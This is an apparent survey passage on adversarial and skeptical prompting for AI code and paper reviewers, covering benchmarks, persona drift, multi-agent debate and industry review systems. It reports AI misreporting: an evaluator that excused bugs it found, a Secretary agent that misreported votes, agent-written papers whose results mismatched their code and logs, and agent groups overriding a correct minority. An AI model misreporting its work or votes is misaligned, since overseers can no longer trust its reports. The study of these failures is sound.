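4. **How firmly an agent held its answer.** Qwen and Inkling expose the probabilities behind their words. Both stayed more than 90% certain of their chosen option on average. After an exchange of disagreement, Qwen's rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 7, while Inkling's barely moved.
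5. **Whether the final answer matched the first.** It did in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

The instruction greatly changed how the agents talked, but few of them ended up with a different answer, so judging the prompt by the tone of the transcript would overstate how well it worked. Even in tone, agents recorded strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Copies of Terra mostly moved from strong agreement to agreement with reservations, and only the mixed groups often leaned towards disagreement.

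Because the tone varied within each debate, the fifth measurement can't show whether an entirely hostile debate would have changed more answers than an entirely friendly one. A supplementary test comes closer to showing this. At 300 points in the mixed debates, Qian privately ordered one agent to oppose whatever it had just read. All of these agents complied, and the agents they opposed became much more argumentative in return. But only 7.7% of the opposed agents switched to another option, compared with 6.4% in the original debates, a difference of about four changes in 300.

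Agents often changed their answers after recording strong agreement with a peer's objection. They did so every time in the all-GPT groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, though there were only 16 to 20 such cases in each kind of group. In one, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", and Inkling pointed out how people usually understand that survey question. Terra hadn't considered this and changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests that such missing considerations are rare when every agent has the same prompt and knowledge, and that designers should give agents different information or tools. This fits the research on hidden profiles in human groups, but Qian hasn't tested it yet.

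None of this shows whether the answers got better or worse. Survey questions about opinions have no answer key, so an unchanged answer may reflect sound judgement or stubbornness. Many agents also had little to argue about. Terra and Inkling, for instance, both began by completely disagreeing that university matters more for boys than for girls. Even under neutral instructions, 65% to 92% of replies recorded strong agreement. These agents' stability is therefore weak evidence that newer models would keep a disputed finding in a code review, where a peer can claim to know a fact that the reviewer missed.

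### How long a role lasts

A model has to keep following an adversarial instruction throughout the conversation. Researchers call the gradual loss of an assigned character persona drift, and have measured it mostly in role-play. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

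With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. About 8 points of that drop came between the first and second ratings, when the student had written only four messages. The researchers then tried several ways of reinforcing the role from that point on.

| Reinforcement | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
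| Full description of the role, repeated | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| Instruction about the behaviour that had slipped | 18.9 | 87% |

In the last method, a separate model compared the student's recent messages with its early ones and wrote a short correction. The 87% is somewhat inflated, because that model could see the ratings used to calculate the final score. The result still suggests that telling a reviewer "your last two comments named no triggering input" would work better than reminding it to be critical. Reminders triggered by signs of drift worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, so a designer can use the fixed schedule, which is simpler.

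Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of fictional characters in conversations of over 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually became more like those the same models gave with no role. This happened faster when the user gave them ordinary tasks than when the user asked the characters about themselves. Code review is an ordinary task, and if a model's skeptic role faded during it, the model would return to its default role of helpful assistant.

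The comparison is inexact because a role that consists of the task itself may well last longer than a personality laid on top of it. Every new piece of code gives a critic something to criticise, while a model playing a vampire has no reason to sound like one when asked for a recipe. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers only indirect evidence. It reports that models with no assigned role drift only slightly from their default character in conversations about coding, and much more in conversations about therapy or philosophy. Coding seems to keep a model close to its default, which would make it harder to sustain a role that depends on departing from it.

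Debate may add to the problem. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Baltaji and colleagues found in 2024 that instructions encouraging debate made agents' personas less stable. It also cites a study from that year in which copies of Llama 2 drifted markedly within eight rounds of talking to each other. Review systems usually allow fewer exchanges than that, but the early drop in the ADHD study suggests that a short limit does not guarantee stability. Starting each round with a new agent, as Qiu and Gill do after every revision, keeps drift from building up across rounds.

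### An opponent that voted yes

Some roles fail before any conversation can weaken them. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 assemblies in which agents drafted a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. Within each assembly, the same model played every part. Half of the assemblies included a Hegemon, an authoritarian opponent meant to resist the others. The debaters proposed articles separately, reacted to the pooled proposals and made their final arguments. A neutral Secretary then drafted the text, and the debaters voted on each clause.

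The Hegemon voted against 94% of the clauses when GLM-4.5-Air played it, and against none when Mistral Small or Elephant Alpha did. In those two models, the Hegemon's opening articles already resembled the other agents', although it wrote them before reading anything from those agents, so the pressure of the debate can't explain its agreement. The result for Elephant Alpha rests on only two assemblies. A concession rule can't fix this, because the agent has no opposing view to concede. An authoritarian character may also be harder for a trained assistant to play than a strict code reviewer. The simplest safeguard is to read the adversary's first proposal before the debate starts.

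Even the Hegemons that did oppose the other agents had no detectable effect on the constitutions. Ricaud and Galushko found the same mix of themes with and without a Hegemon. The procedure gave the opponent very little power. Only the Secretary could add its arguments to the text, and the agents voted after the Secretary had finished the draft. A single vote couldn't have defeated a clause, and the Secretary misreported some of the votes. Since a constitution can't be marked right or wrong, the other agents may have been wise to ignore an advocate of authoritarian rule. But under the same procedure, a critic that had found the missing page of orders would have just as little power.

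## Benchmark tests on code and paper review

In those assemblies, the opponent could object but had no power over the text. Adversarial Review gives its critic more power, because the main agent can't edit its code until the reviewer and the critic have agreed on one review. Qiu and Gill tested the system on three coding benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent.

### Adversarial Review and its main rival

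In each cycle, the reviewer approves the frozen code or asks for changes, and a new critic checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises the review and the critic judges it again. After they agree, the main agent edits the code and a new cycle starts, unless both agents approved the code at once.

In MARS, the main competing method in these tests, a meta-reviewer weighs the verdicts of the three isolated reviewers. If it rejects the author agent's answer, it sends suggestions for a revision.

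Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed MARS to use less computation than debate. On exam questions and school mathematics, it was about as accurate as debate and used roughly half the tokens. With GPT-4o mini on a set of graduate-level science questions, MARS scored 48.3% using 7,903 tokens per question, while debate scored 47.5% using 17,083. Reviewing did not always improve accuracy much, though. On MMLU, the same model scored 85.7% with MARS and 85.0% with a vote among independent answers, and the vote used just over a third as many tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't test MARS on code.

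### Programming contests

LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems and uses hidden tests to check whether a program is correct. Qiu and Gill used 105 problems, 57 of them hard, and built their system one step at a time.

| Method | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent alone | 81 (77%) | 35 |
| Main agent criticises and revises its own code | 81 (77%) | 35 |
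| One reviewer | 81 (77%) | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 79 (75%) | 34 |
| MARS | 86 (82%) | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 91 (87%) | 43 |

(The paper's text gives MARS 85% and 43 hard problems. The margins in the same passage match the table's lower figures, so the table is probably right.)

Adversarial Review solved five more problems than MARS, which is weak evidence that one design is better. Even if it solved every problem MARS did, two equally good methods that disagreed on five problems would have all five favor the same method about 6% of the time. If MARS solved any problems that Adversarial Review missed, the evidence would be weaker.

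The ten-problem lead over the main agent alone is more solid, but the critic may not account for all of it. With one reviewer, the main agent revised its code once. In Adversarial Review, it keeps revising until a version passes on a first reading, so it gets extra attempts as well as a critic. Qiu and Gill write that removing the critic would leave the single-reviewer design, but that is true only if the repeated revisions are removed too. A fairer comparison would give a lone reviewer the same number of rounds.

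### Matching human reviewers' comments

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests reviewing more directly than contest problems do, because it scores the reviews themselves. It uses 350 pull requests (proposed code changes, with their discussion) from public projects. The human reviewers' comments serve as the answer key, and a language model judges whether an agent's comment matches one of them. The judge's agreement with human annotators is 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

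The score combines two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of the agent's comments that match a human comment, and recall ($R$) is the share of the human comments that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If people left four comments and an agent left six, three of which match the people's, the agent's precision is 50%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.6. An agent can't get a high F1 by commenting on everything, which would give it very low precision, or by reporting only the one bug it is sure of, which would give it very low recall.

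Qiu and Gill ran their reviewer and critic on 100 pull requests, with no editing of the code.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, first prompts | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |

With the first prompts, adding a critic produced worse reviews than using a single reviewer. Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five as fabricated.

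In the other case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected that it contained a bug. Qiu and Gill checked by hand and confirmed the bug. The reviewer replied with a confident general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, so the final review left out the bug and scored 0.286 on this pull request. MARS, in which reviewers can't talk one another out of a finding, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

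### Three permitted verdicts

The remedy kept the same two agents and changed only their prompts. The critic now has to end with one of three verdicts, and each requires a different response from the reviewer:

- **Agree.** Every reported bug is real, and the critic has nothing to add. The reviewer keeps its findings as they are.
- **Disagree, with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding. The reviewer corrects the finding or drops it.
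- **Disagree, with a concern.** The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it. The reviewer must settle the question by citing code.

The last verdict handles hedged concerns by letting the critic ask for evidence without dismissing the finding. It doesn't fit the case of the lost bug, where the critic was challenging an approval. Under another line in the reviewer's prompt, the reviewer must include any bug the critic says it missed, which would have kept the real bug in the review. But the critic doesn't have to give evidence, so the speculative bug from the first case would also be included.

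F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533 with the new prompts, the best score of the five. However, Qiu and Gill tested them on the same 100 pull requests that had exposed the two failures, so the wording may suit those pull requests better than others. The rival methods were not revised in this way. Qiu and Gill could have run a fresh test on Kumar's other 250 pull requests.

The margin is also modest. F1 doesn't convert directly into a number of bugs, but if people and agents each left five comments on every pull request, the new prompts would produce 38 more matches than the old ones, out of a possible 500, and 15 more than two independent reviewers. We also can't tell from F1 alone whether the agents found more bugs or raised fewer false alarms.

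The benchmark favours reviewers that object. Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, so the test includes no changes that people simply approved. The benchmark counts a comment about a real bug as a mistake if the human reviewers missed that bug.

The scores are hard to compare with Kumar's results, in which eight models found 15 to 31% of the issues that people had raised. An F1 of 0.533 requires a recall of at least 36%, even with no false alarms. The two studies may have used different instructions or pull requests of different difficulty. All eight models also did worse when Kumar added more of the surrounding code and tests to the prompt. A reviewer often needs another file to judge a bug like the missing page, so letting it open files as needed may work better than pasting them all into the prompt.

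### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues reported in open-source Python projects. An agent has to edit the project so that it passes hidden tests. Adversarial Review fixed 376 issues (75.2%), MARS fixed 363 (72.6%) and the agent alone fixed 358 (71.6%).

Adversarial Review fixed 18 more issues than the agent alone but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, so each extra fix took roughly as many tokens as 97 unreviewed attempts. Whether the lead is more than luck depends on how often the two methods had different results. If Adversarial Review fixed 24 issues that the agent alone missed and failed on 6 that the agent alone fixed, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If those numbers were 59 and 41, the same lead could easily be chance.

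This test used the older prompts with two verdicts, so it is not evidence about the remedy. Adversarial Review also had the agent write a plan and have it reviewed before changing any code, while MARS reviewed only the finished change. The plan may account for some of the lead.

A critic helped fix one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart erased the user's setting to hide axis labels, so the labels reappeared. The agent alone and MARS both added code to restore the setting after it was erased, and both failed the tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it. The main agent then removed the step that erased the setting. Its patch passed the tests and was about 20 lines long, less than half the length of the others.

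In another issue, from the astronomy library Astropy, review led the main agent to expand the fix beyond the request, and the patch failed. The request was for an option to include extra header rows when writing a table. Working alone, the agent added the option in 24 lines and passed. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not reject the question as outside the request. The main agent then added a new `read()` function and removed an existing setting.

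Every method's prompt included an instruction to fix exactly the issue and add no features. The Adversarial Review instructions list eight things for the reviewer to assess, from clarity to security, but not scope. The MARS prompt does include an instruction for reviewers to check for unrelated additions. Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks scope, which would be easy to test.

### What a hostile reviewer costs

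The question about `read()` was plausible, but acting on it was a mistake. A harsher reviewer catches more bugs but also raises more objections of this kind, and they add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 proposed changes contain a flaw. A mild reviewer catches 60% of the flawed changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. A hostile reviewer catches 80% and wrongly rejects 30%.

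| | Mild reviewer | Hostile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes caught (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Sound changes rejected (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Precision | 60% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts | 84 | 72 |

The hostile reviewer catches four more flawed changes but raises 16 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a flaw does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true of software that handles payments. But people may start to ignore a reviewer that is wrong in 60% of its rejections, in which case the extra catches would have no benefit.

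Precision also depends on how many changes are flawed. If 50 of the 100 changes had a flaw, the same hostile reviewer would have a precision of 73%. A benchmark in which half the code is faulty can therefore make a harsh prompt look much better than it would in a project where most changes are sound.

### The same code with a different description

Wording can make a reviewer harsher or milder without making it better at telling good code from bad. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed this by giving eight models the same code with different surrounding text. The main test used 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security flaw and 435 counterparts without one. The table shows how four wordings changed the share of flawed code the models detected, compared with a neutral request.

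| Added or changed wording | Change in detection |
|---|---|
| Recognising safe code avoids delays | −25.4 points |
| Missing a flaw can lead to a security breach | −0.2 points |
| Check that the code follows security guidelines | −3.5 points |
| Find violations of security guidelines | +16.1 points |

The warning about a breach made almost no difference, perhaps because models already associate this task with that risk. Mentioning delays gave them a new reason to approve, so a team that tells its reviewer not to hold up releases could miss many real problems.

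Telling a model that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" also usually lowered detection, by 18.4 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling them only that the code had passed its pre-merge checks lowered it by 4.6 and 2.3 points. The "SAFE" label hardly affected GPT-5.2, but a "VULNERABLE" label lowered its detection by 9 points. These results support withholding the author's covering note in the page-count review, since a note describing the change as tested and ready contains a similar claim.

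The request to find violations is the closest of these wordings to an adversarial role prompt, and its benefit mostly disappears once false alarms are counted. When asked to find violations rather than check compliance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 16.9 points more of the flawed code but also flagged 23.4 points more of the sound code. Across all models and wordings, detection and false alarms rose and fell by almost exactly the same amount. The two invented reviewers show the same pattern, differing by 20 points on each measure. When sound changes outnumber flawed ones four to one, equal rises in both rates produce four new false alarms for every additional flaw detected.

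The model sometimes reached a correct verdict without finding the flaw. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 correctly changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable after reading that a senior security engineer had written the code. It identified the flaw in only two and was partly right in two more. Scoring only the verdicts would count all nine as successes, which is a good reason to make reviewers name the input that triggers a fault.

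The models did poorly at this task however Shahriar and colleagues worded the prompt. Precision stayed around 50%, which random flagging would also achieve because half the code in the set was flawed. The required format also limited explanations to ten words. A reviewer that can reason at length or run the code might gain more from a harsher prompt.

### Reviewers told to refute findings

A refuter could remove most of a hostile reviewer's false alarms while keeping most of its extra catches. Suppose it checks the hostile reviewer's 40 rejections and dismisses 18 of the 24 false ones and 2 of the 16 correct ones. Precision and recall would both be 70%, better than the mild reviewer's 60%. But if it dismissed half of each kind, precision would stay at 40% and recall would fall to 40%.

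*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in security libraries, compilers and other software. For each suspected flaw, some agents argued that it was real while others, the refuters, tried to disprove it. In the first stage, the refuters saw the claim but not the argument for it. Later stages added more refuters, a practical test and a critic from a different model family. The process eliminated about 135 of 171 suspected flaws, or 79%.

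That percentage is weak evidence of the refuters' judgement, since a refuter that dismissed everything would reach 100%. Agarwal did not measure how many of the eliminated flaws were real, and did not remove the stages one at a time to see which mattered. Outside acceptance of the surviving findings is better evidence. They led to four entries in the public catalogue of security flaws and to several fixes that the projects adopted.

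The process initially rejected at least one real flaw. The refuting agents unanimously dismissed a bug in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to require at least 174 MB of data. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the bug matter, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The bug became one of the four catalogue entries only because a person had overruled the refuting agents.

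Agents made the opposite mistake before the practical test became compulsory. More than 80 agents, some with adversarial roles, endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, including all ten assigned to check it. They had all made the same false assumption about how the program handles a wrong key. A new agent compiled the program, ran three test cases and showed that the flaw did not exist. Adversarial roles did not help against an error that every agent shared. Using a different model sometimes helped with such errors, and it found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first model family had approved.

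Asking a reviewer to look again is an easier way to apply pressure, but it mostly adds false findings. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of findings per piece of work from 9.3 to 15.2. Real errors rose only from 2.64 to 3.03, while false findings rose from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight new false findings for each new real error. The paper's explanation is that the first round catches the easy errors, and a reviewer that still has to report something starts to speculate.

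### Strict and lenient paper reviewers

Reviews of research papers usually include a score, so researchers can measure separately whether a prompt makes a model stricter and whether it improves the model's ranking of papers. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Its scores averaged 1.46 points higher than those of human reviewers on a ten-point scale. Instructions to be selective, including one to choose the lower score when undecided, reduced the gap to 0.20 points.

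The model's ranking of the papers hardly changed. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.377 before and 0.387 after, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A still stricter prompt told the model to form a score and then usually lower it by about a point. This nearly eliminated the gap in average scores, but the correlation was only 0.321, so a team that checked only the average would have chosen the prompt with the worse ranking.

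A harsh role can also push most papers to the same score. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model told to act as the most critical member of a programme committee gave about 73% of submissions a 6, after previously giving most of them an 8. In another of the paper's tests, where the acceptance threshold was 5, the model gave passing scores to 479 of 500 rejected papers. A 6 would still pass, so the harsher tone would not have corrected most of these decisions. According to *PRISM* (2026), human reviewers adjust the severity of their criticism to the merit of the paper, which a blanket instruction to be tough can't do.

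The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers and then each review all 117 under the same guidelines. Codex with GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 2.89 out of 10, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gave 3.95, and Kimi Code with K2.5 gave 5.69. Acceptance required an 8, and neither Codex nor Claude Code gave any paper more than a 6.

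Favouritism explains little of this spread. Every author received its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code. After adjusting for each reviewer's severity and each author's average score, the agents rated their own papers only about 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than expected. A team that switches to another reviewer model may therefore see a large change in rejections even if the quality of submissions stays the same. Before switching, it could run both models on some old submissions and adjust the threshold.

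However, calibration can't reveal faults that don't show in the paper. A separate reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as human submissions to a leading conference. When Zhang and colleagues compared the papers with their code and logs, they found mismatches in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. One paper on compilers reported results for 87 test programs, but the files contained results for only 20.

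## Observations from working systems and their logs

An agent's log can show whether the agent missed a fault or noticed it and then dropped it, which a benchmark that scores only the final review can't show. In March 2026, Rajasekaran of Anthropic described such logs from the development of a system that builds web pages and complete applications.

### An evaluator that excused the bugs it found

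Agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks generic. Agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

Rajasekaran therefore gave the assessment to a separate agent, the evaluator. The evaluator was also lenient towards work by language models at first, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

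In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. This is pre-conceding, because nobody had replied to its objections. In Qiu and Gill's tests, by contrast, the critic gave in after reading a counterargument. A concession rule that applies only to an author's replies would not have prevented pre-conceding. The evaluator also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

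The remedy had several parts:

- Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and revised the prompt to correct them. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds.
- For design work, the prompt included example gradings with detailed scores. These aligned the evaluator with Rajasekaran's preferences and kept its standards from drifting.
- For applications, each criterion had a hard threshold, and the work failed if any score fell below it. The evaluator could still score too generously, but it couldn't excuse a low score by pointing to strengths elsewhere.
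- The evaluator used the running application through a browser, clicking through it as a user would.
- Before the coding agent started on a feature, it and the evaluator agreed on how to test the result. One stage of a project had 27 such criteria.

The last measure commits the evaluator in advance, much as the model reviewer's prompt asks for the correct page count before showing the code.

The revised evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Its standard was one person's judgement, and that person also assessed the finished applications, so another team might need different revisions.

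### What the evaluator was worth

Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though a wall blocked part of the level, and it cost over 20 times as much to produce.

This comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution because the full system also had a planning agent, which expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. In the design experiments, the first attempts were better than pages made without a special prompt, before the evaluator had given any feedback. The agent making the pages had also received the grading criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling it what good work looked like, which costs far less than repeated reviews.

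A drastic simplification made the system's results worse, and Rajasekaran found it hard to tell which parts had been essential. The next attempts removed one part at a time. By then Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could do many of the easier tasks reliably without an evaluator.

The evaluator still helped with harder tasks. In a music program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't capture sound. That run took about four hours and cost $124. Newer models can probably do more tasks unaided, so a team should repeat the comparison when it changes models.

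In another experiment at Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a shop and gave too many discounts and free items, so the company added a "CEO" agent to supervise it. The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The CEO also refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but we can't judge how strict it was without knowing how many it approved. The drop in discounts is weak evidence for the CEO's judgement because one of its rules was a minimum profit margin of 50%, which ordinary software can enforce.

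### How medical teams lose disagreement

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied logs more systematically in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They examined six research systems in which agents play medical specialists and answer benchmark questions, some about images. None of the cases involved live patient care.

The researchers collected 3,600 logs and used 720 of them to identify ten recurring types of failure. Two clinical experts then annotated another 360 logs and found no new types. An automatic auditor called MedAgentAudit then checked 14,400 cases for the ten types. Four of the ten types involve disagreement that the agents suppressed or left unresolved.

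| Failure | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% | Agents link a sign in the skull to opposite rotations of a bone, and a reviewer calls their analyses consistent |
| The group overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | A radiology agent sees enlarged ventricles in the brain, but the answer follows two agents that call them normal |
| The final answer ignores contradictory reasoning | 5.48% | Three specialists choose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer |
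| An agent's role outweighs the evidence | 28.76% | The final answer follows the agent labelled "Radiology" against two others, without a check of the scan |

These percentages include cases in which the agents never disagreed, so there was no correct minority to override. The rate among cases with a correct minority must therefore be higher than 5.11%.

The failures were more common in later rounds. Agents that combined the specialists' views overrode a correct minority in 3.75% of first-round checks and in 17% to 19% of checks in the second and third rounds. They ignored contradictory reasoning in 3% of checks in the first round, 53% in the second and 70% in the third. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because the cases that reach a third round are probably the hardest for agents to agree on.

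The auditor also made mistakes. To test it, Zhu and colleagues had medical experts check 200 cases in which it had reported a failure and 200 in which it had not. The experts rejected 48 of the reported failures (24%) and found 6 that it had missed (3%). If these error rates applied equally to every failure, the true rate of overridden minorities would be

$$0.0511 \times 0.76 + 0.9489 \times 0.03 \approx 6.7\%$$

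The auditor's false alarms and misses partly cancel out, so the reported rate is roughly right, although the error rates differed between kinds of failure.

In 98.42% of cases, the auditor found agents repeating their initial views instead of checking the source again. These agents were already firm, and in several examples another agent left the disagreement out of its summary. Telling the specialists never to concede wouldn't prevent that. A designer could instead require the summarising agent to list every dissenting view beside the evidence that answers it. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions, but they did not test whether this leads to better decisions.

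### Code reviewers in daily use

Several software firms have published figures on automated reviewers that their own engineers use:

- Atlassian's reviewer, which Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, wrote over 54,000 comments in a year. One model writes the comments, a second checks their facts, and a trained filter removes those that engineers seem unlikely to act on.
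- Uber's system, the subject of *uReview* by Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), has separate assistants for bugs, coding conventions and security. Another model grades their comments.
- OpenAI trained a model specifically for reviewing, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It can read the whole project and run code.
- Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised reviewers. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a coordinator removes duplicates and doubtful findings, and reads the code itself when it is unsure.

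The table also includes Anthropic's Code Review.

| Reviewer | Comments acted on | Same figure for human comments | Other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues) | 38.7% | 44.5% | |
| OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues) | 52.7% | | Over 80% of reactions positive |
| Uber (Roy Choudhary and colleagues) | 65% | 51% | 75% of comments rated useful |
| Anthropic | | | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect |
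| Cloudflare | | | Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of proposed changes |

Uber's figure has since risen slightly to 67%, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives a rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written guidelines.

None of these is a false-alarm rate. Engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it incorrect, and Tantithamthavorn and colleagues observed that Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the rating buttons. If Anthropic's engineers marked only one in ten of the wrong findings, and those marks covered 1% of all findings, then 10% of all findings would be wrong.

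Cloudflare's override rate is even harder to interpret. An engineer can force an approval by writing "break glass", but seldom needs to, because the system approves most changes with only minor problems. It also closes a finding when the engineer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If the engineer disagrees and gives a reason, the coordinator decides whether to accept it or argue back. It makes sense to let an accountable person dismiss a finding, but another agent in the engineer's place could close the objection about the missing page of orders just by replying "won't fix".

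### When a comment counts as acted on

Atlassian and Uber also differ in how they decide whether a comment was addressed. Atlassian checks whether the commented lines changed in the next version of the code. Uber reviews the final code five more times and counts a comment as addressed if none of the new reviews repeats it.

A false alarm can pass Uber's test by chance. If the reviewer raises a false alarm 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that all five new reviews will omit it ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The comment would then count as addressed even if the author ignored it. Uber's 51% for human comments isn't a fair comparison with the automated 65%, because it comes from internal audits that counted only comments the author considered bugs.

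Atlassian's measure can be wrong because a changed line may still contain the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a program that should reject quantities of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. Reformatting the line makes the comment outdated but fixes nothing. After a later repair, the program rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A full repair fixes this, but another edit makes the program accept zero again.

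Alenezi tested this problem on artificial program histories containing 441 reported faults. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line changed was wrong for 72.9% of the versions that still contained the fault. Alenezi designed the histories to include such cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens at Atlassian or anywhere else.

Even a real change doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors sometimes make a needless edit to satisfy a reviewer, and sometimes ignore a correct warning because the fault is too minor to fix. The rates also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

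This last gap matters most when the same model writes and reviews the code. At OpenAI, authors acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But if the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer doesn't comment on the resulting bug, so the bug doesn't affect either percentage.

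### Why the firms ask for fewer objections

Rajasekaran made an evaluator harsher, but these firms have mostly tried to make their reviewers raise fewer objections. Cloudflare's prompts include a list headed "What NOT to Flag", which covers theoretical risks and suggestions to use a different library. Cloudflare's reviews average 1.2 findings. Uber suppresses categories of comments that engineers have found unhelpful, such as remarks on style. *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to* (Yarger and Rogal, 2026) describes engineers who learn to scroll past noisy reviewers.

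The difference probably depends on who receives the objections. Rajasekaran's evaluator sent its criticism to an agent that would work through every point, while the firms' reviewers write to busy people who may stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction. When a checker's job is to grade a model during training, they accept more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes. For a reviewer that people use, they want findings that maximise

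$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the cost of checking any finding, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage from a wrong one. A finding is worth reporting if

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

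Suppose that checking a report takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 5. A bug that would later waste two hours is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 12% sure of it, but for a flaw that would waste 15 minutes, the reviewer should be more than 75% sure. A prompt that sets one level of harshness for everything will therefore suppress some serious warnings or let through too many trivial ones.

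Trębacz and colleagues found that instructions could move a reviewer between reporting only the most certain faults and sharing "as many findings as possible". Reporting more findings caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. When they let GPT-5 read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

Two firms also compared individual components. Uber kept the same model for writing comments but changed the model that graded them, and F1 on its internal benchmark differed by 4.5 points between the two best combinations. Roy Choudhary and colleagues write that filtering and the overall design mattered more than the prompts, but give no figures for this.

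At Atlassian, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how closely its comments matched those of human reviewers. Removing the persona, an instruction to act as a software engineer, changed the results by no more than 3 percentage points. The second model's fact check also had little effect, while the trained filter helped considerably. But the persona wasn't adversarial, and similarity to human comments is only an indirect measure of how well a fact check removes false ones.
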